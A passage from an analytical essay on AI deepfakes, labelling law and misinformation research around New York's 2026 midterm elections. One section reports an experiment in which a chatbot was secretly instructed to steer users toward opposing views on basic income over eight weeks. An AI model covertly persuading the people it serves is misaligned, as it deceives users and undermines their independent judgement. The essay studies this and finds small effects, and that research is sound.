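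New York's rule is much narrower than California's. It exempts satire, lets only the depicted candidate sue, requires actual knowledge and does not apply to platforms. This addresses several of Mendez's objections, but the rule still regulates speech based on its content and prescribes the label's wording. The satire exemption also doesn't remove all of the burden, because a comedian who can't predict whether a judge will recognise the joke has a reason to label it anyway, as Blakeman's campaign did after one call from a reporter. A ban like the one Hochul proposed would be harder to defend.

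In May 2026, City & State described the New York provision as untested, and the rulings from California, Minnesota and Montana don't bind New York courts. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court (the order is linked in Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *New York Regulates AI Generated and Posthumous Images*). But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and subdivision 5 was still law in the summer of 2026. Section 230 is the more immediate federal limit, and New York's lawmakers drafted the rule to avoid conflicting with it.

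### Whether labels appear

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 political videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October 2026. More than 70% of them did not disclose their use of AI, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

The share of videos without a label does not measure how often the law was broken, because the count was national and many states have no labelling rule. Some of the videos used AI only in place of stock footage, which might not need a label even in New York. The researchers could count only the AI-made videos they recognised, so if undisclosed AI is harder to recognise, the true share without a label was higher.

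The figure means that a missing label gives voters very weak evidence that a video is genuine. Suppose a tenth of the political videos in a voter's feed are AI-made, 30% of those carry a label, and genuine videos never do. An unlabelled video then has about a 7% chance of being AI-made, compared with 10% before the voter checked for a label.

### What labels do to belief

People respond to labels, though not always in the way lawmakers intend. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false", probably because many people assumed that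 AI had written the whole article.

New York's label has the same weakness, because the word "manipulated" doesn't identify which part is untrue. A campaign might use AI to stage a scene that illustrates an opponent's real vote. The label would be accurate, but some viewers would wrongly conclude that the vote never happened.

A label also leaves much of a fake's influence intact. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some first read a warning that the video was fake. The warning reduced the video's influence, but many participants still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. An attack ad could likewise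 influence a viewer who has read the label and knows the scene is invented.

Labelling only some fakes can also make the unlabelled ones more credible. Pennycook, Bear, Collins and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The Implied Truth Effect*, using fact-checkers' warnings rather than AI labels. In one experiment with 1,568 people, participants who saw no warnings would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. Another group, who saw warnings on some of the false headlines, would consider sharing 16.1% of those with a warning and 36.2% of those without. People apparently took a missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the headline. If AI labels have a similar effect, a rule that honest campaigns follow and forgers ignore could make the forgers' unlabelled fakes more believable.

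Labels also change what people think of the candidate behind an ad. In 2024, researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed about 1,000 people ads by fictional candidates, with or without an AI label of the kind that state laws require. The label lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate who made the ad, and in attack ads it hurt the attacker rather than the target. This may deter some campaigns from making deepfakes, but it also gives those that do make them a reason to omit the label, especially in New York, where the most a campaign risks under subdivision 5 is a court order and the other side's legal costs.

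## How much AI-made falsehood reached voters in 2026 and what effect it had

Experiments on labels show that a deepfake can influence people who watch it in a study, but not how many voters came across one in 2026, or how many changed their minds or stayed home because of it. Polls don't show this either. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that 85% of Americans told Marist in March 2026 that they expected AI-made political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, but this measures worry rather than exposure or effect.

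### Four quantities

A headline about AI in an election may refer to any of four things, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- **How much AI content people made.** A researcher needs a defined body of material to search, such as all television ads, and a reliable way to recognise AI in it.
- **How much of it was false.** Somebody has to take a fair sample and check what each item claims.
- **How many people saw it.** Platforms hold the best data. Even their view counts need care, because one person can watch a video five times and many viewers can't vote in the race.
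- **Whether it changed a belief, a vote or turnout.** This takes a comparison between people who saw the material and similar people who didn't, preferably with chance deciding who saw it.

A high figure on one of these measures may accompany a low figure on another. For example, a campaign can spend a million dollars on an ad in which only a sunset is AI-made, and a text message with a false polling date costs almost nothing to send.

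### What campaigns spent

The best-known figure for 2026 is the $187 million that campaigns spent promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms. That was more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, took these numbers from the fact-checker Loreben Tuquero at Poynter. The multiple is so large mainly because spending in 2024 was so small. The Wesleyan Media Project had found only $50,000 of it in that cycle, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), a report from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

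The Wesleyan Media Project's running totals show how the spending grew during 2026. The first total comes from *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and the second from *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Rogelberg (2026) reported the October total for Fortune in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

| Date of count | AI ads identified | Spending on them |
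|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| October | 220 | $137 million |

The Wesleyan Media Project identified AI ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and AI visuals it spotted in its own tracking of television and online advertising. It then added up the ad-tracking firm AdImpact's estimates of what sponsors paid to run each ad. The project calls the total an undercount because it is often impossible to know whether an ad's makers used AI. Some of the growth may reflect closer attention from reporters, who wrote far more about AI ads in October than in May.

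This method finds expensive and notorious ads more easily than cheap and obscure ones. The 220 ads cost an average of about $620,000 each, while a deepfake that a campaign posts to its own account adds nothing to the total. The partisan split may also be slightly off if journalists were more likely to write about a deepfake of an opponent than about an AI-made crowd scene in a positive ad.

The sums are also modest beside the rest of the campaign. As of May, AI ads made up about 1% of the nearly $2 billion in spending that Wesleyan Media Project had counted in congressional and governor's races. The share was surely higher by autumn, but the $187 million for the whole cycle is about 40% of the $463 million that the two parties and their allies spent on Senate ads alone between 28 September and 11 October (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026).

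### How much of it was false

None of these totals separates true ads from false ones, and the Texas Senate race shows how hard that would be. In an ad from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, the Democratic candidate James Talarico smiles in front of a Texas flag, seems to call radicalized white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat, and adds, "So true. So true." Talarico never filmed it, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). But PolitiFact reviewed AI ads about Talarico and found that the clips of him reading posts from X were fake but the posts themselves were real.

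An ad like this shows a candidate speaking their own words in an invented performance, with a fabricated tone and smile. It is certainly a deepfake, but whether it is misinformation depends on whether the checker looks at the quoted position or the scene. Other AI ads invented the content too. In one that Xinhua describes, the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughs over cards with slogans that wish death on America and cheer the 9/11 attacks. In another, Iranian leaders take scimitars to a Star of David at a party given by James Fishback, who was running in the Republican primary for governor of Florida. Few viewers would think the party was real, but some might believe afterward that Fishback sympathizes with Iran.

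Much of the false or misleading material in 2026 needed no AI. *Common Themes in the 2026 Midterms* (Robertson, Farley and Cuno-Booth, 2026) reviewed the claims that FactCheck.org had examined in close congressional races. The common themes were inflation, the Jeffrey Epstein files, transgender issues, data centers and rural hospitals, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Campaigns mostly distorted votes, quotations and statistics, as they have for decades. More than 260 ads contained the words "sex change", and groups spent $91.5 million on such ads in Senate races, about half as much as was spent on AI ads nationally. Some of the "sex change" ads may also have been made with AI, and not all were misleading, since a few were from Democrats defending themselves.

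Fact-checkers saw a similar mixture just before the vote. A separate *Media Monitor* (2026) from Newsroom America summarized a week of fact-checks by Lead Stories. Two of the items were fake local television reports with AI-made narration. In one, the Maine politician Troy Jackson had supposedly threatened to cut staff in half with an axe. The other claimed that former staffers had accused Sherrod Brown of Ohio of sexual assault, and NewsGuard linked it to a Russian influence operation. Lead Stories also covered two falsehoods that a person could have made in a few minutes without AI: an invented post in which Donald Trump declared victory, and a story about Pennsylvania election workers destroying Trump ballots. The ballot story began on a Facebook page categorized as "comedian" and lost that context as it spread.

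### How many people saw it

NewsGuard's midterm tracker counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims on 12 platforms by 26 October, EconoTimes reported. That is an average of 13.5 appearances per claim. NewsGuard did not say that all the claims were AI-made, so the total may include some made without AI. The total also doesn't measure how many people saw the claims.

The tracker is better evidence of where falsehoods travel. A week earlier it had listed 382 appearances of 27 claims, 55% of them on X, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). Fourteen of the 27 claims had started there. X relies on Community Notes, which are corrections written by users that appear under a post if enough other users rate them helpful. NewsGuard found notes on only 13 of the false midterm posts it reviewed, and the posts without notes had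 drawn millions of interactions, according to EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026). At least four false claims that Elon Musk shared had no note. One share from an account that size can reach more people than hundreds of obscure posts, so counting all appearances equally can mislead.

"Interactions" include likes, replies and reposts, so one user can add several to the total, and a reply saying "this is fake" also counts. View counts have similar problems. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the Citizens for Sanity ad in which Talarico sings in a dress drew millions of views. *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that the group paid a six-figure sum for the campaign around this 15-second clip. But the viewers included people outside Texas, people who watched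 because of news coverage, and people who had chosen a candidate long before.

Some operations produced a lot of material, but the size of its audience is unknown. According to Ahmed, OpenAI reported in October that it had stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some of these outlets were legitimate, but a story in a small outlet may reach very few American readers.

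National totals don't measure how much of this reached New Yorkers. The state's most visible AI material came from a candidate, Bruce Blakeman, who put his name to it. The best evidence on anonymous fakes during early voting and on Election Day would be voters' complaints to the attorney general and the election boards, together with the platforms' view counts for the state. The view counts are needed because people who believed a fake wouldn't have reported it.

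### False voting information and false claims about candidates

A false claim about a candidate sways a voter only if they see it, believe it, care about it and are still affected by it when they fill in the ballot. A false voting date or poll site can keep even a firm supporter from voting if they believe it, because it doesn't have to change their opinion.

A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin between them by two votes, while a supporter who doesn't vote changes it by one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fake video reaches 10,000 voters and 1% of them switch. The margin moves by 200. If a robocall with a false date reaches 10,000 supporters of one candidate and 2% of them miss the election as a result, the margin also moves by 200. But the robocall has also kept 200 people from voting, which is a serious harm even if the result is the same.

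Researchers could measure the second kind of harm more directly. Election offices record who voted, so someone with the list of phone numbers that received a false call could compare those people's turnout with that of similar voters who got no call. Because the ballot is secret, researchers studying persuasion have to ask people how they voted or infer it from precinct totals.

Claims about the count can spread after the polls close. On 9 November, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined a bar chart that compared the 2022 House vote with projected totals for 2026. People were falsely sharing it as proof that Democrats had found 20 million new votes out of nowhere. The chart came too late to affect anyone's vote in 2026, but it could still damage trust, which Bode and Groome say election officials consider their most valuable asset.

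### What the results can show

Talarico won. He had been one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, an NPR report published after the election (Javaid, 2026).

His victory shows that a candidate can win despite a barrage of deepfakes, but not that the ads had no effect, because nobody knows how many votes he would have received without them. They might have lowered his vote share by two points, or raised it by winning him sympathy. The ads were also a small part of an expensive contest. The Wesleyan Media Project found that campaigns and outside groups spent over $112 million on advertising in the Texas race in less than three weeks of September.

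National results also don't show that AI ads lose elections, even though Republican groups made most of the ads and Republicans lost heavily. The national mood was against the party, and struggling candidates may be more willing to try something new. The Republican strategists who spoke to Javaid said campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had much left to try.

The research company Open Measures monitors online communities where harmful content circulates. In its post-election assessment, *After the Vote*, published on 24 November, Jared Holt reported that the election results had heightened tensions within political communities but had not spurred disruptive activity. This is reassuring about unrest, but that kind of monitoring would not detect a voter who quietly believed a false claim or went to the wrong poll site.

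### The case that AI can shift elections

People who expect large effects usually begin with cost. Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower and former engineer, told Xinhua that it is now extremely cheap to run information operations of a quality that was impossible in 2016. She added that an operator can keep making small changes to a post until some versions get past a platform's moderation. A month before the vote, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), based on an analysis by the law and policy site Just Security, argued that the danger had not defined 2024 but was still growing.

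Experiments with chatbots have found large persuasive effects, though cheap production alone doesn't show that falsehoods persuade anyone. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports several such experiments and cites others. Its main topic was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. In one part of the study, people had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their existing view. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued, compared with support among people who chatted about autumn.

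The researchers report most results in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers are spread. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations moves a person from the middle of the group to ahead of about 64% of it.

| What participants experienced | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| One open conversation about basic income, at the end of the main study | 0.36 |
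| One conversation about basic income with DeepSeek V3.2, in a separate online survey | 0.56 |
| The same with Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.82 |
| A conversation task with a chatbot told to favor social media | 0.17, and 0.10 three weeks later |
| Conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, average of nine trials | 0.45 |
| Eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued about basic income | 0.03 |

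A shift of 21 points would decide almost any contested election, but in all the rows except the last, researchers assigned or paid people to have the conversation. These studies measured what a chatbot can do once somebody is reading its arguments on a chosen topic, not how many people would have that conversation unprompted. Questions asked minutes afterwards also can't establish what people will think on Election Day. The social media test, however, followed people for three weeks, and well over half of the effect remained.

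It is also easier to change people's minds about basic income than about a race between two parties, because few Americans have firm views on basic income and few politicians talk about it. A voter who has disliked a candidate for ten years has already heard many of the arguments and has probably found answers to them.

### The case that little has changed

The opposing view is that a shortage of persuasive material never limited propaganda. People have limited interest in politics and mostly choose sources they agree with, and those who want to believe a falsehood don't need a realistic picture of it.

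Evidence on this question usually comes from the 2024 election. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls days after the New Hampshire robocall, and that sixteen states passed laws about AI. AI misinformation was less widespread than expected. PolitiFact concluded that AI had played no outsized role in spreading misinformation that year, and that bad actors had mostly relied on older techniques such as misrepresented and staged images.

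This evidence is a weaker guide to 2026 than it looks because it comes from a period when campaigns hardly used the technology. PolitiFact reported that a November 2025 study found campaigns had been wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public. By June 2026, there were signs that this attitude was changing. The new laws may also have deterred some people. Either way, fakes might have had an effect if more voters had seen them.

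The best direct evidence for small effects comes from the rest of the experiment by Velez and colleagues. They built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of use, they randomly assigned 3,160 participants to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version.

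The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation. It changed support for the $1,500 payment by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on this question could be zero.

People were exposed to less than "eight weeks of persuasion" suggests. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the topic come up, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even then, 40% of participants never saw it mentioned.

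Rarity explains only part of the result. The covert instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If it affected nobody else, the effect on those who heard the argument because of it was roughly

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation against 212 in the open one. Timing may also have widened the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect at once, while some covert arguments had had weeks to fade. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was about three times as large, though that comparison was no longer random.

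Participants who used the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. A company that pushed harder would therefore risk losing users, but a government or campaign running its own chatbot might not care about that.

The field study came much closer to ordinary use than a survey does, but the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than it would normally get. On the other hand, the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. Training a model specifically to persuade might have a larger effect.

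People seldom talked to chatbots about politics in 2026. In the last week of September, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and about one in 10,000 asked for a recommendation on how to vote, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which 8% of adults had used a chatbot for information about the election. These figures make it unlikely that chatbots shifted many votes in 2026, although a small shift could still matter in a close race.

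The evidence on deepfakes of candidates is less direct. A fake video in a feed resembles a campaign ad more than a conversation, and Velez and colleagues note that ads also have only small effects on how people rate candidates. AI-made attack ads would have to be much more persuasive than ordinary ones to change many election results, and nothing from 2026 suggests that they were. An anonymous fake that viewers take for real news could do more damage than an ad that names its sponsor, particularly if it appears too late to rebut.

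Neither side's experiments cover false voting information. A wrong closing time can cause someone to miss voting without changing their political opinions, so a small average effect on opinions doesn't show that few votes were lost.

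## Skepticism and checking with election offices as advice

The guide advises voters to be skeptical of what they see and hear and to check voting information with an election office. Researchers have tested skepticism far more often than checking, and many of their results are discouraging.

### Skepticism and discernment

A skeptical voter believes less of everything. A discerning voter believes true items and rejects false ones. If T is the share of true items a person believes and F the share of false items that person believes, discernment is

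D = T − F

People who believe everything and people who believe nothing both have a discernment of zero. A warning that lowers belief in true and false claims equally makes people more skeptical but no more discerning.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a voter believes 80% of genuine items and 40% of fakes before reading a warning, and 65% and 25% afterwards. Discernment is 40 points both times. But if 95 of every 100 items the voter sees are genuine, the warning increases the number of mistakes:

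| Mistakes per 100 items | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine items rejected (of 95) | 19 | 33.25 |
| Fakes believed (of 5) | 2 | 1.25 |
| Total | 21 | About 35 |

If a share p of the items a voter sees are fake, and a warning lowers the voter's chance of believing both real and fake items by d, the average number of mistakes per item changes by d(1 − 2p), which is an increase whenever fewer than half the items are fake.

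A warning can lead people to make more mistakes overall even if it makes them better at telling fake items from genuine ones. If 5 items in 100 are fake, the warning has to lower belief in fakes 19 times as much as belief in genuine items to keep the total number of mistakes the same.

The total counts all mistakes equally, but believing a false polling date can keep someone from voting, while doubting a genuine clip of a speech may do very little harm. The warning in the example would be worthwhile if believing a fake did more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a genuine item. That is plausible for a false polling date but hard to accept for ordinary campaign material.

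Most people also seem to be fairly skeptical already. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled data from 67 experimental articles, with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants generally rated true news as more accurate than false news, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Pfänder and Altay conclude that raising belief in true news could improve discernment more than lowering belief in false news. Fact-checkers had already examined the false items, some of which may have been easier to reject than a good deepfake.

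### What warnings do to belief

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online experiments on warnings, both run in 2020. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the genuine recording and half saw a deepfake made with face-swapping software and other footage of the same actor. Half of each group also read a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

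On a seven-point scale, the warning raised belief that the deepfake was fake by 0.5 points and belief that the genuine video was fake by 0.73 points. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so the warning made people more suspicious without helping them tell which video was real.

The second experiment, with 1,925 people, used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Among participants who read a warning, 34.6% agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% of those who did not. The warning also made participants 14.1 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that Romney had at some point supported women's access to abortion.

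These results may not fully apply to the guide. The warning appeared directly above the video, few people had seen a political deepfake in 2020, and participants weren't told how to check the clip. Ternovski and colleagues caution that other ways of informing people might not have the same effect.

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) compared six kinds of message, presented as mock Facebook posts, in a study of 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Two of the messages were fact-checks, two gave tips on judging news, and two were news coverage of misinformation. Participants then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

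The tips for spotting fake news are the closest match to the guide's advice. Among Americans, they lowered ratings of false claims by 0.14 points and had no statistically significant effect on ratings of true ones. They also did not significantly improve Americans' discernment. News coverage of misinformation lowered belief in both true and false claims. Fact-checks worked best, lowering ratings of false claims by 0.35 to 0.37 points, and were the only messages that improved Americans' discernment.

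The results were weaker elsewhere. In Poland, none of the messages improved discernment, and news coverage made discernment worse when it didn't mention how limited misinformation is. In Hong Kong, none of the messages significantly affected belief.

When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. James released the guide twenty days before Election Day, so if it works like those posts, any good or harm from reading it once would have mostly faded by the election. Constant news coverage of deepfakes could have a more lasting effect.

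A fact-check answers a particular question, so it is more like a call to the county board than a general warning. Clark and Lewandowsky compared general and specific warnings in their second experiment on deepfake confessions. Some participants read only that deepfake videos exist, while others read that the video they were shown had been flagged as a deepfake. The researchers also put both warnings on a genuine recording. The table gives the share of each group who thought the fictional official in the video was guilty of taking a bribe and based that judgment on what the video showed.

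| Warning | Genuine video | Deepfake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 86.5% | 3.2 points |
| General | 82.1% | 62.5% | 19.6 points |
| Specific | 65.8% | 47.1% | 18.7 points |

The general warning made people less willing to rely on the video, but no more likely to think it was a deepfake. It reduced reliance on the deepfake more than on the genuine video, which looks like better discernment. However, each group had only 34 to 40 people, and the researchers' main analysis did not find that the warnings worked differently on real and fake videos. The researchers recommend avoiding general warnings because these could make people cynical about all video, but their figures don't settle whether that happens.

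Even after the specific warning, nearly half the participants relied on the deepfake, compared with 10.4% of a control group who couldn't hear the incriminating words. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who accepted that the video was fake still used it to conclude that the man was guilty. Because the whole case was fictional, some may have treated the confession as part of a story, and the researchers say they cannot rule out such explanations.

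Fakes of politicians seem to have a similar effect. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study in which manipulated clips lowered support for their targets even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. Giving people more reasons to doubt a deepfake may not help much either. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* used a deepfake of a witness accusing someone of a crime and found that undermining the witness's credibility did not make the warning more effective.

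Other researchers have had better results. One of them reports in The Conway Daily Sun that written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) states its main finding in its title. But it cites a 2023 reanalysis of earlier experiments, which found that games meant to build resistance to misinformation did not improve people's ability to tell true news from fake.

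The disagreement comes partly from what researchers measure. If participants catch more fakes after training, they may have become more discerning or just more suspicious, and researchers can tell which only from their answers about genuine items. What people learn also matters. The warning about Romney's video gave viewers no way to tell real clips from fake ones, whereas a lesson may teach them what to look for, at least until the generators improve.

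### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron popularised the term in 2019. Jim Fouts, a Michigan mayor, had tried the tactic in 2017, when recordings emerged of him making derogatory comments about women and Black people. He called them "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were genuine.

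Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether such claims work in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four was still in office or running for it. Some participants then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. The control group saw no response.

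The false claims worked well against written reports. In the two experiments that used both text and video, they raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations. In the first of these, about 44% of the people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim. Claiming that the report was fake also won more support than apologizing, and at least as much as a simple denial.

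Remarks on video were much harder to dismiss. In February 2021, neither version of the claim helped a politician whose remarks were on video. In November 2022, the claim that blamed opponents raised support for the politician by 0.14 standard deviations, but the claim about uncertainty again did not help. The claims generally did not lower people's trust in the media.

The results for video are reassuring, but they predate 2026, when anyone could make a convincing clip in minutes. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments, and Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* suggests that false claims that real videos are deepfakes could work better as awareness grows. People may have believed real videos in 2021 largely because they thought video was hard to fake, but by 2026 the attorney general's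 office was telling voters that it isn't.

The source of the claim probably matters too. In the experiment with the bribery confession, a false warning on the genuine video reduced the share of people who relied on the video from 89.7% to 65.8%. The warning seemed to come from a social media platform, which had no obvious reason to protect the official. A candidate might therefore gain more if an apparently neutral account calls a recording fake than if the candidate does.

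The guide is right that a fake may have no visible flaws, but a candidate caught on a genuine recording could say almost the same thing to deny it. A voter should want evidence about the particular recording, such as a longer version, a witness or a second camera. Conversely, Schiff and colleagues point out that if people find video so believable, they may not believe a politician who truthfully calls a clip fake.

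### Emotional or surprising news

"If you see emotionally charged, sensational, and surprising content, be especially cautious," the 2024 guide said, according to Newsday. The 2026 version has similar advice, which has some basis because people who make fakes can exploit the attention that negative and novel stories attract.

But much true news is both emotional and surprising. On 13 July 2024 a gunman shot Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, and eight days later Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. Either report would have matched the guide's warning signs. Voters could have checked them in about a minute, but anyone who disbelieved them without checking would have missed two major events of the campaign.

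Some of the attorney general's own messages would also trigger the skepticism the guide recommends. On Election Day in 2026, James's office warned that a ballot dropped in a mailbox might not be postmarked until the next day or later, possibly too late to count, and urged voters to take their ballots to a polling place or the county board instead, according to *New York election hotline offers help through 9 p.m. Tuesday* (2026). The warning was genuine, though a last-minute message telling people not to mail their ballots sounds very much like voter suppression. The week before, the office had issued a notice, also accurate but alarming, that the law prohibits armed federal officers from policing the polls (*New York outlines voter protections as early voting continues*, 2026).

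Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 items in 100 are fake, and that 60% of fakes and 30% of genuine items are emotional or surprising. Out of 100 items, 3 fakes and 28.5 genuine items would then be emotional or surprising, so only about one in ten such items would be fake. That is nearly double the overall rate of fakes, which is a good reason to check an emotional or surprising item but not to reject it.

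The Romney experiment tests this problem almost directly. The researchers chose the clip because the statement was true but unexpected from a Republican, and the warning made people doubt it.

Surprise also depends on what a person already believes. In the experiments that Pfänder and Altay pooled, people were considerably more skeptical of news that went against their politics. A voter who is told to distrust surprising content could use the advice as one more reason to dismiss a true report about a favorite candidate, and never apply it to a false report about the other side.

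### Doubt paired with a check

Defenders of the guide can reply that it gives voters a way to check claims as well as reasons to doubt them. *New York warns voters to verify AI-generated election claims before sharing* reports that voters should confirm voting instructions with the state or county board before acting on an unexpected message or sharing it. The warnings in most of the experiments didn't include comparable advice.

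Checking can make up for the harm done by general skepticism if people do enough of it. In the worked example, the voter made 21 mistakes per 100 items before the warning and 34.5 after it. If the voter checks a share c of all the items, chosen at random, and a check always gives the right answer, the number of mistakes after the warning is

34.5 × (1 − c)

This falls below 21 once c is above about 39%. Nobody checks 39 of every 100 items in a social media feed, but a voter may get only one or two unexpected messages about a polling place in a whole campaign and can easily check them all. So the reply is convincing for voting logistics, but it gives little support to the advice to be skeptical of photos, videos and audio about candidates in general.

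The guide's advice also assumes that doubt leads people to check. A field experiment with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper, suggests that it sometimes does. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues showed some readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. This lowered their trust in news, including the newspaper, by 0.1 standard deviations. But daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterward, and subscribers were 1.1% more likely to stay for at least five months.

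The readers trusted news less in general but used a reputable source more, perhaps because it had become more valuable to them. However, the 2.5% increase is small, and a visit to a newspaper's site doesn't show that anybody looked up a particular claim. The readers also already had a source they valued, so a New Yorker who has never visited the county board's website might react differently.

Research on professional fact-checkers supports leaving a message to investigate it elsewhere, a practice researchers call lateral reading. In a 2019 study, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford compared ten fact-checkers with ten historians and 25 undergraduates. The fact-checkers quickly left unfamiliar sites and opened new tabs to find out who was behind them. They reached sounder conclusions in less time than the others, who often stayed on the page and judged it by its appearance.

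But a general web search can make matters worse. Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that people who searched online to evaluate false news articles became more likely to believe them. Searches about a new falsehood may return mostly low-quality pages that repeat it. Chatbots aren't a safe substitute either. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* cites research which found that fact-checks from large language models can make people worse at judging headlines.

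The guide's advice avoids most of this trouble for voting logistics because it directs people to a particular office. A voter only has to reach the State Board or the right county board, which has the authority to answer, instead of judging a page of search results.

### A text about a changed polling place

Suppose a voter in Rochester gets a text on the morning of Election Day. It says that a burst pipe has closed the usual polling place and gives the address of a new one, with a link and a number to call. Pipes do burst, so the message could be true. Following the guide, the voter would do roughly this:

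1. **Leave the message.** The voter doesn't tap the link, reply, or call the number in the text. If the text is a fake, the number may lead straight back to whoever sent it.
2. **Reach an election office independently.** The voter types in the State Board's web address or uses its roster to find the Monroe County Board of Elections. Horner likewise tells voters to use government websites for this, not chatbots.
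3. **Use the voter lookup.** The State Board's online tool asks for a few details, such as name, date of birth and county, and gives the voter's assigned polling place.
4. **Call the county board if doubt remains.** An emergency change might not appear in the lookup tool at once, so a call is worthwhile when the text describes something that happened that morning.
5. **Report a false message.** The voter sends the details to the attorney general's office, ideally with a screenshot of the text and the sender's number.

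If the text turns out to be true, the voter goes to the new address and has lost only a few minutes.

Polls close at 9 p.m., and anyone in line by then must be allowed to vote. A voter who gets a suspicious text about their polling place at 8:30 should check the location and go vote before reporting the text.

### Where the check falls short

A forged notice can use the county's seal, a copied signature and a realistic web address. Voters who look up the election board's website or phone number independently can still check the notice, because the forger doesn't control either. But people who think a notice comes from the board have no obvious reason to check it with the board. They may also trust a call because the right name appears on their phone, although callers can falsify that, as the caller behind the Biden robocall did. The advice works best if voters confirm any unexpected change,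 no matter who seems to have sent it.

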